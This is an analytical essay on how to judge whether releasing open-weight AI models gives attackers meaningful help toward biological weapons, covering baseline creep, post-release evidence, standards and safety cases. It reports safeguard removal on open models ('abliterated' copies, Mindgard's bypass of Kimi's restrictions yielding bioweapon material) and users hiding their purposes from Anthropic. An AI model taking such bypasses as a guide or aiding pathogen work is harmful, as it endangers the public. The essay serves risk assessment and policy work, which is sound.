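Suppose each new open model raises a novice's chance of success by 5 per cent of its previous level, and developers treat any increase below 10 per cent as immaterial. Every release then passes when its developer compares it with the previous one. The table starts from the 6.6 per cent success rate in Active Site's internet-only group, and the increases are invented.

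| Releases | Total increase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 28% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 63% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 108% | 13.7% |

Ten releases raise the chance of success by 63 per cent, and 15 releases more than double it. No developer has made a false statement or published a model that was materially more dangerous than its predecessor. If they had all compared their models with the original baseline, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

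No feasible trial would detect one of these steps. The first raises the success rate by about a third of a percentage point. Under the assumptions used earlier, researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to rule out an increase of that size. Real progress is less regular, and some releases will add nothing. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, so the increases that do occur are permanent.

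A single poorly tested release can raise the baseline much faster. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. If that model gave novices serious help, then under a definition like Reflection's, every later model of equal ability would add nothing material and could be rated Limited. Later developers could reach that rating even after careful testing, because the comparison doesn't take into account whether the earlier release was acceptable.

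Mistakes spread in the same way. If a developer underestimates its model's dangerous abilities because it didn't try hard enough to bring them out, others will treat that model as a safe precedent. The error may go unnoticed for several releases, since each developer checks only whether its model differs from the last one.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Tse and colleagues combine an assessment of marginal risk with "red lines", outcomes they treat as unacceptable, and they want warning levels for open models to be more cautious than those for closed ones. A developer using such a system could still argue that its model adds little, but it would also have to say how close the available models had come to the red line. Reflection is already training a larger open-weight model, and reports that Beam's abilities were still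 improving when Beam's training ended. Comparing the new model with whatever is available on its release date would not show how much open models had improved since Beam.

### What withholding one model would achieve

A developer could reasonably object to a fixed limit if Kimi K3 had already crossed it, because withholding Beam wouldn't have removed Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. Legitimate users would have lost a cheaper model, and a terrorist could still have downloaded Kimi K3. Beam also refuses dangerous requests more often than most of its rivals, so casual misuse might fall slightly if people who never alter their models switched to it.

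This is a good answer when the new model is clearly weaker than several others, equally easy to alter and no cheaper to use. It is less complete when the models are equal. Two models with the same score may get different questions right, and a person can ask both. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one will be right 84 per cent of the time. A novice may not know which to believe when they disagree, but agreement would be a useful sign that the advice is right, especially since plausible wrong advice was one of the things that held back Active Site's volunteers. Models trained on similar material tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit of using both is probably smaller than this. Comparing average scores can't measure that benefit, and neither could Reflection's trial, because it gave each person only one model.

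The objection also treats other developers' decisions as fixed. One company's restraint can't undo another's past release, but it may affect what others publish next, because companies compete and cite one another's releases as precedents. If each of the ten developers in the example reasons that its own step is too small to matter, all ten will go ahead. No developer can prevent this alone, which is a reason to want a common limit, but it doesn't prove that any one developer would reduce the risk much by holding back.

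The benefits of a release also depend on which open models are already available. If Kimi K3 already gives researchers and companies most of what Beam would, they lose less when Beam is withheld than they would if there were no other open model. Beam's lower running costs and stronger refusals may still be worth having. But if a developer counts only the danger its release adds, it can't fairly count the whole value of open models as a benefit. Tse and colleagues add that a company can release a model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out. A developer that isn't sure how its model compares with the others can keep it on its own servers while it finds out.

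## What is seen after release

Experience after release can more easily refute a claim that a model gives no meaningful help than confirm it. If police seized a plotter's computer and found that an open-weight model had solved a problem he had been stuck on for months, the claim would be in serious doubt. When a developer compares a new model with older ones, readers may find it reassuring that the older models have been public for months and nobody is known to have started an epidemic with them. But a year could also pass without a known attack because nobody had tried yet, or because somebody had tried and failed unnoticed.

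### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test an open-weight model as soon as they can download it. In her October 2026 interview with RAND, Guerra describes a study in which her team tested several of these models. The team found that they were about as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap to remove. She concludes that a highly capable model without refusals is "within reach of many capable actors". She doesn't name the models or the tests, or say how much removing the safeguards cost, so her finding is hard to compare with other results, such as SecureBio's scores.

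The study is good evidence that refusals would not protect those models, but it is less informative about uplift. Guerra calls tests like her team's "snapshots" and says it is hard to assess whether a model would help with the technical work or perhaps motivate someone to attempt an attack.

Governments test released models too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to act against China's AI developers. The findings CNAS highlights are security flaws, weak safeguards and political bias. A developer could accept all of these findings and still say that its model lacks the information needed to help a bioterrorist.

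A developer may not fix a problem found after release. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 without changing the weights. This took a week, and the model then produced material on terrorism and biological weapons, CBS News reported. CBS didn't mention a biologist checking whether the material was correct. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back by the time of the report.

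The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights argued that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The companies' argument is strongest for ordinary software, where users have a reason to install the fix, whereas an attacker has good reason to keep the unfixed model.

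### Thousands of altered copies

An attacker may not need to remove the safeguards himself. CBS News reported that in the autumn of 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models altered to stop refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, says "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also describes thousands of altered versions of advanced models on the site.

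The figure of 8,000 comes from a search, and nobody has checked each model. It may include several sizes or file formats of the same altered model, and some of the alterations may not have worked. It also misses models with other labels, such as "uncensored", and any copies people share elsewhere. A better survey would count the distinct original models that have a working altered version, and test how well each version still answers questions about biology.

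Altered models are easy to find, which weakens any safety argument that relies on attackers being unable to alter a model. It is much less clear what people do with altered models. Many users probably want one that will write violent fiction or answer without a lecture. The number of copies is weak evidence of how many people have asked an altered model for help with a pathogen, or of whether the help was any good.

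### What Anthropic could see

The developer of a closed model can look at what its users ask. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) described misuse of Claude, including biological misuse, that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all but one of the cases, the users had worked with the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its Fable or Mythos models.

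Five of the case studies concern research that could have supported biological weapons development. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got around regional blocks and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In one case, according to WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

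Anthropic's report describes the safety measures that alerted the company to the cases, as Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes. The company banned the accounts, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It left the institutions, the countries and the biological details out of the public report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside biologists from judging how dangerous the work was.

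Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Work on a vaccine can look like work on a weapon, and the company chose to be cautious because missing a real plot could be disastrous. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces that they want to build a weapon and kill everybody, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The five cases may therefore include harmless research, and other users may have hidden their purpose well enough to avoid detection. If Anthropic reports ten cases next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have got better at finding it.

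The cases also don't show how much Claude helped. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know what the same people could have done without it and whether the work succeeded in a laboratory. But the New York Times describes the users as scientists, whereas most of the human trials studied novices. Trained people evidently find these models worth using for sensitive work, even when they have to get around controls.

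### What the developer of an open model would see

If the same scientists had run Beam on their own computers, Reflection would probably have seen only some downloads. Download counts don't reliably show even how many people use a model, because one person can download it several times or share a single copy with a whole laboratory. The scientists wouldn't have had to hide their location or explain their research, so the behaviour that looked suspicious to Anthropic might never have occurred.

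Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can keep records and block requests. But those records belong to the host, and people who want privacy can run the model themselves. Users whom Anthropic bans may do this. Better monitoring of closed models could therefore push some dangerous use towards open ones, where it would go unrecorded.

A developer's statement that it has received no reports of biological misuse, even if true, is very weak evidence that none has occurred. It would probably have received no reports even if five groups had misused the model. Anthropic searches for misuse, so finding none would be somewhat stronger evidence in its case.

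An attacker who uses a private model, and so never sends a prompt to a company, could still attract attention by ordering DNA or buying equipment. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published by RAND (2026) in August, recommends combining signals that look harmless alone but together form a warning. Suppliers could help stop a plot this way without learning that a model was involved, so a foiled plot might not add anything to what is known about open models.

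### Models that become more useful after their tests

What people can do with a published model changes over time, even if no one alters its weights. Better supporting software can make a large difference, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws showed.

In biology, much of this software consists of specialised tools that design new genetic sequences or predict how a protein will behave. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents built on language models can manage initial interactions with such tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommend testing agents' design abilities next. Some of the tools are already powerful. In one experiment, mentioned in a RAND podcast (2026), AI models designed entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria rather than people. An agent that can operate today's tools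 may also be able to operate better ones released next year.

Cheaper computing helps users because they can afford more attempts. Beam did much better at evading DNA screening when only the best of its three attempts counted. In an invented example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If the price of computing falls by nine-tenths, those ten attempts cost what one used to. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a program can check it but hard if the only way to check it is a month of laboratory work.

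Further training can add knowledge that the developer left out or never had. How much it adds depends on the data available. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of the biological data from drug companies is proprietary, so access to it is already restricted. She is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. As scientists publish more of them, someone retraining an old model will have better material than its developer's testers had.

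People can also use a model alongside others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because they can examine it without a closed provider's controls and monitoring. An open model that knows little virology could therefore still help someone get virology information from a stronger closed model, and a test that asks the open model biology questions would not detect this.

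Defenders can use better models as well. Hugging Face used one to investigate OpenAI's break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. That argument is about computer security, but defenders would probably be slower still in biology, where they may have to develop a vaccine, test it and make millions of doses.

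### Counting years without an attack

No mass-casualty biological attack is known to have involved help from AI. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as credible but still to come, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen.

The record is evidence against the most alarming possibility, that publishing a capable model would quickly make such attacks common. If attacks happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on *r* of about 3/*t*, which is the rule of three again. For the 16 months between OpenAI's release of gpt-oss and December 2026, the limit is about 2.2 attacks a year. At a rate of ten a year, at least one attack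 would almost certainly have been seen in that time.

Even one attack every ten years would be a terrible rate, though, and 16 months are far too short to rule it out. The record provides little evidence about a more plausible effect, such as the one Righetti estimates. He puts the annual risk of an epidemic started by individuals or very small groups at 0.15 per cent without the help from AI that he imagines and 1.0 per cent with it. The table gives the chance of a period without an attack under each assumption, and how much such a period would reduce the odds that the higher figure is right.

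| Time without an attack | Chance at 0.15% a year | Chance at 1.0% a year | Odds of the higher risk divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 99.8% | 98.7% | 1.01 |
| 10 years | 98.5% | 90.4% | 1.09 |
| 50 years | 92.8% | 60.5% | 1.5 |
| 100 years | 86.1% | 36.6% | 2.4 |

Sixteen months without an attack is very weak evidence about which figure is right. It would take about 81 years without one to halve the odds that the higher figure is correct.

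This calculation overstates what the record shows, because it assumes that an attack could happen on the day of release. An attacker needs time to learn, obtain materials and repeat failed experiments. If that takes two years, no attack that began with gpt-oss could have happened by December 2026, and the 16 months provide no evidence about such attacks. The strongest open models have been available for an even shorter time.

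The calculation also assumes that people notice attacks. In 1993 members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the authorities did not learn that anthrax had been released until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A mass-casualty attack would be much harder to miss, but failed attempts are more common and would be more useful for measuring uplift. If an attacker destroyed his computer, investigators might never learn that he had used it to consult a model.

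Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. This finding covers only AI agents acting on their own initiative, so it would still hold if a person had asked a chatbot for advice and then done the work himself.

### Intent, materials and organisation

The lack of attacks might have nothing to do with the models. Very few people want to start an epidemic. Anyone who does would need materials, money, a place to work and enough patience or discipline to finish, while guns and vehicles are much easier to obtain. Guerra similarly describes technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole path to an attack. In August 2026 she told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

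If the sceptic is right that few people will attempt an attack, the overall risk is lower, but the absence of attacks is even weaker evidence about whether models help. There would be almost no attacks however much or little help the available models gave. A developer who explains the absence of attacks by the rarity of attackers therefore can't also treat it as evidence that its model is harmless.

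Intent and organisation also weren't enough for Aum, a cult with money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. The anthrax it sprayed in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines and is not known to have made anyone ill. The attack failed at least partly because of technical mistakes, which a good adviser can help people avoid. Aum is only one case, but it suggests that technical help can matter even when a group has the will and the means.

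Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the models available at the time had already raised the danger. They want benchmarks based on the key elements of a successful project, and think wider measures may be needed to avoid a catastrophe. The absence of an attack since then doesn't refute them, for the same reasons it doesn't prove the developers right.

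Attackers have used chatbots to plan attacks with simpler weapons. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public on the internet. The case shows that a person planning violence may turn to an ordinary chatbot, but it doesn't establish uplift.

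An altered open-weight model is free to download and needs no account, and someone else may already have done the difficult work of altering it. Terrorists' preference for simple, cheap tools is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that they will use such a model than to doubt that they will use complicated laboratory robots. Their preference for simple weapons is a better reason for doubt, because a model can make a biological attack easier and still leave it harder than driving a car into a crowd.

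RAND's report also distinguishes between attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with few resources, but a state or a well-funded group can work around such barriers and may be deterred only by higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. The absence of attacks might therefore reflect a lack of skill among lone individuals and a fear of retaliation among states. A new model could help individuals overcome their lack of skill without changing states' fear of retaliation.

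Investigators would learn more about uplift from examining a handful of failed plots than from another year without an attack. When they seize a suspect's computer, they could record which models it held, what the suspect asked and whether the answers solved a problem that had stopped the work. They would still have to judge what the suspect would have managed without the model, and they would see only the plots that were detected.

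## What developers do now, and what standards ask of them

The years after a model's release provide little evidence of how much it helps attackers, so most of that evidence has to come from tests before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four practices suited to open weights. Developers had used all four for one family and none for most families.

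### What the survey shows

Paskov and colleagues call the four practices "proportional evaluation". They argue that developers took most of their evaluation methods from closed models, and that these methods miss risks that arise when anyone can obtain the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the survey among its evidence that developers seldom test their models under malicious fine-tuning.

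The exception is probably gpt-oss, because no other release in that period seems to have combined adversarial fine-tuning with outside review and published results. "Most" of 37 means at least 19 families, so no more than 17 can have met some of the practices but not all. The count gives every family equal weight, but a missing evaluation matters much less for a weak model than for one like Kimi K3. A count limited to models that beat experts on biology tests would be more informative.

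Developers may also run tests that they don't publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) recorded that Meta had reported expert-designed tests for biological and similar risks but had given no details or numerical results. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. If, to use invented numbers, a third of developers tested thoroughly and half of those, and no others, published results, then a fifth of the developers that published nothing would have tested thoroughly. Outsiders couldn't tell which ones, so they would have no reason to trust any particular developer that published nothing.

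Outsiders can check some things once the weights are public, but these checks come too late to affect the release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for the open models of Meta, Z.AI or Alibaba as of November 2025.

### Lower thresholds for open models

In a framework from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They reason that a closed model's safeguards and account controls reduce the risk.

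They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights. Suppose a company treats a closed model as dangerous at a score of 60 on some test and sets the limit for open models at 50. An open model that scores 40 as published and 52 after fine-tuning would be over the limit. The two adjustments should cover different risks so that the developer doesn't count the same one twice. Testing an altered model allows for tampering, while the lower limit can allow for the lack of monitoring and for better methods in future. The framework doesn't say how much lower the limit should be.

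Tse and colleagues would set that limit by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable once DNA suppliers screen their orders reliably. This makes sense, but weights spread to every country, including those with the weakest screening.

The result puts a model in one of three zones:

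- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones release.

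The green zone is stricter than current practice because a developer must consider altered copies before placing a model there. The framework is more lenient about the amount of testing, which depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed ones. Models well below them need only a simplified evaluation. But all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison scored above the human reference on the pathogen test. As closed models improve, a model that outscores experts could fall "well below the frontier" and get a lighter check, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

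### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The framework uses Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. Z.AI said in August 2026 that, because of the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It said it then opened access more widely, including through its servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

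Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find problems while it can still fix them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a better classifier or refusal is no lasting fix for an open model, so the early stages are most useful if a bad result can stop the developer from releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues don't say what result would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

A delay before publication isn't evidence of safety testing either. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on research by the analysis firm RedMonk, reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgement.

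### Naming the attacker before the test

A developer can make almost any test look reassuring by deciding afterwards which attackers it represents. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang bases on research into terrorism, biosecurity and computer security.

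Two of the human trials described earlier covered little of the range of these attributes. The last column of the table describes an invented group that neither trial represents.

| Attribute | Active Site's trial | Reflection's trial | A group neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Four hours of training in using models | Ordinary use of a chatbot | Can fine-tune a model |
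| Prior knowledge | Two weeks or less of relevant laboratory work | No science background | Two trained biologists |
| Organisation | Each person alone | Each person alone | Five people sharing the work |
| Infrastructure | Full laboratory | None, written plan only | Improvised laboratory |
| Money | Materials supplied | None needed | $200,000 |
| Time | Eight weeks | Five hours | Two years |

With only three levels for each attribute, there would be 729 possible attackers, too many to test, so a developer would have to choose a few and justify the choice. One sensible approach is to pick attackers who are both fairly common and likely to gain a lot, and then change one attribute at a time. If people with a year of laboratory experience gain much more than beginners do, for instance, the result for beginners doesn't show how much the experienced people gain.

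Profiles would also reveal assumptions that determine a test's outcome. Under Zhang's scheme, Meta would record in advance its assumption that attackers aren't experts in developing language models, listing it as a low level of technical sophistication, so that reviewers could challenge it.

### What governments require

The European Union has the most demanding rules. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes its AI Act as the first binding, risk-based framework of its kind. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate and adversarially test them,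 report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Under the code, each company defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, explains why, and goes ahead only if it judges that the model meets its criteria. The code doesn't require proof of no uplift, so a company that found some could still publish the weights if it could justify the risk. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and for companies to take account of how they release the model. An open model that relied on refusals would have trouble meeting those requirements.

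Other duties fit open models poorly. A developer can't report incidents it never hears about. People who alter a model can become responsible for it under the Act if they change its abilities or risks significantly. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest counting a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. On the estimate given earlier, even an attacker with $1 million could afford only about 24 per cent of the computation that went into gpt-oss. A person planning a biological attack is also unlikely to comply with the Act.

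The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers measure the risk of misuse before they deploy a model and judge that risk by what the model adds to existing tools. This is close to the marginal claim. The guidance is voluntary, so it can't require developers to prove anything. California's SB 53 is binding, but Zhang describes it as requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the federal government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. If so, open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, get less scrutiny than models that a company can switch off.

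### How much proof to ask for

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to publish a model, because they disagree about who should bear the remaining uncertainty.

One view is that the developer should show the model is safe before releasing it. Only the developer can run tests at that stage, it gains from publishing, and the people who would die in an epidemic have no say. A mistaken release also cannot be undone. Transformer argues for a version of this approach in which stronger models face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users.

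If "show" means "prove", however, the standard amounts to a ban. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, likewise finds that no current method of managing the risks of open-weight models offers hard guarantees. A workable standard would require good evidence that any increase in an attacker's chance of success is below a stated limit. People would then have to debate the limit, which is more useful than debating whether zero risk is possible.

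A second view is that a developer need only support the marginal claim, that its model adds no meaningful help to what is already available, because withholding such a model protects nobody. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that if American rules penalise open models, other countries will lead in making them, and attackers can download those models just as easily. The marginal claim still has the weaknesses described earlier, but a developer can also address the absolute claim, as OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card does.

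On the third view, the benefits of a release can justify real uplift. The companies behind the July 2026 letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argue that openness helps people find and fix faults. They also point out that closed models can fail or leak, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter had 235 signatories by the end of the week, according to @IT. These are serious arguments, but anyone who uses them to justify accepting uplift has to compare the benefits with the expected deaths.

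A forum essay from 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, attempts that comparison. Its author estimates that publishing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths would come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. (An added chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths, so the estimate depends on a higher chance or on some pandemics being much worse.)

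That is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year at the essay's range of $1 million to $10 million a life. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths, for a somewhat different scenario, would put the loss at $12 billion to $120 billion, which the ordinary benefits might well exceed. So people who agree on the dollar value of a life could still reach opposite conclusions.

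The author still thinks that release would probably do more good than harm, for a different reason. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On these estimates, a year of open releases would be justified if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

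Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. The author accepts that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could increase the danger. One commenter objects that safety researchers have hardly used the largest open models, so most of the benefit may come from small ones. Anyone who doubts the takeover estimate can count only the ordinary benefits, which the author considers too small.

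The essay's defence of open release is also more limited than its conclusion suggests. The author wouldn't campaign for open releases and thinks it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to decide on one alone. The author would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half. Anyone using the argument to defend a model released in late 2026 would have to show that the model can't speed up research that much. The author also wants developers to test their models properly, filter out virology data and support better screening of DNA orders.

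Even people who put the benefits first need the tests, because a developer can't weigh benefits against a harm it hasn't tried to estimate.

### A model safety case

A developer could combine these requirements into a safety case for the absolute claim. The case would start with a statement specific enough to be proved false. For example, the developer might claim that, compared with using the internet and no AI, the model raises the chance of completing a set laboratory project by less than 3.3 percentage points for people with basic training in biology who work alone or in groups of up to five for a year. The developer would then have to support each step of an inability argument and say beforehand what would stop the release.

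| What the developer has to show | Evidence | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the attackers named in the claim | Attacker profiles, registered before testing | Reviewers find that the tests leave out some of those attackers |
| The testers can bring out hidden ability | Outside specialists try to recover a known skill from a control model | They fail to recover it |
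| The altered model lacks the abilities that matter | The same specialists fine-tune the model and test it against limits fixed in advance | It exceeds a limit |
| People gain little from using it | A trial of the altered model against an internet-only group, using harmless tasks | The confidence interval for the increase reaches the margin |
| The result will last | A gap between the scores and the limits, and a retest just before publication | Newer methods close the gap |

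The developer should set its limits before anyone sees a test result. If publishing the limits would help attackers, the developer can give them to an outside reviewer and publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that stops matching if the text changes. This would address part of the criticism in METR's *gpt oss methodology review* (2025), which concerned thresholds that OpenAI had set but not shared. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the limits were strict enough, because a fingerprint shows only that they haven't changed.

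Outside testers need the weights themselves, and sharing them creates some risk of theft. A theft would matter a great deal if the developer planned to publish the model but cancelled the release after bad test results, so the testers should work on secure computers. They should also be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

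The hardest part is making it realistic to cancel a release. If a test is late or unclear, the developer should keep the weights private by default, and can offer the model on its own servers in the meantime. A fixed timetable would make cancelling harder. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. The models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. That condition is valuable, but a company that has promised a model by a certain date will want the model to pass. The agreement would need to let the company miss the date without a penalty, or publish an older model instead.

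If a model fails the trial, its developer could still try to support the marginal claim by comparing it with a rival model fine-tuned in the same way. But the developer should say publicly that it has abandoned the absolute claim.

The human trial would be expensive. Active Site spent $1.9 million on 153 people, about $12,400 per person. At that rate, with the group sizes calculated earlier, ruling out a doubling of the success rate would cost about $4.3 million, roughly the estimated cost of the computation that trained gpt-oss. Ruling out the 3.3-point increase in the example would take about 1,400 people and $17 million, and ruling out a one-point increase would take about 15,200 people and $190 million. Larger trials might cost less per person, but few companies would pay this much for each release, and a regulator required to be proportionate could hardly demand the largest trial.

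Developers could recruit fewer people by sharing a trial. Four developers running separate trials to rule out a doubling would need 1,400 people in total. If they compared all four models with the same internet-only group, they would need 875. But an unusually successful internet-only group would make all four models look safer than they are, so the developers would have to make that group larger or accept the risk.
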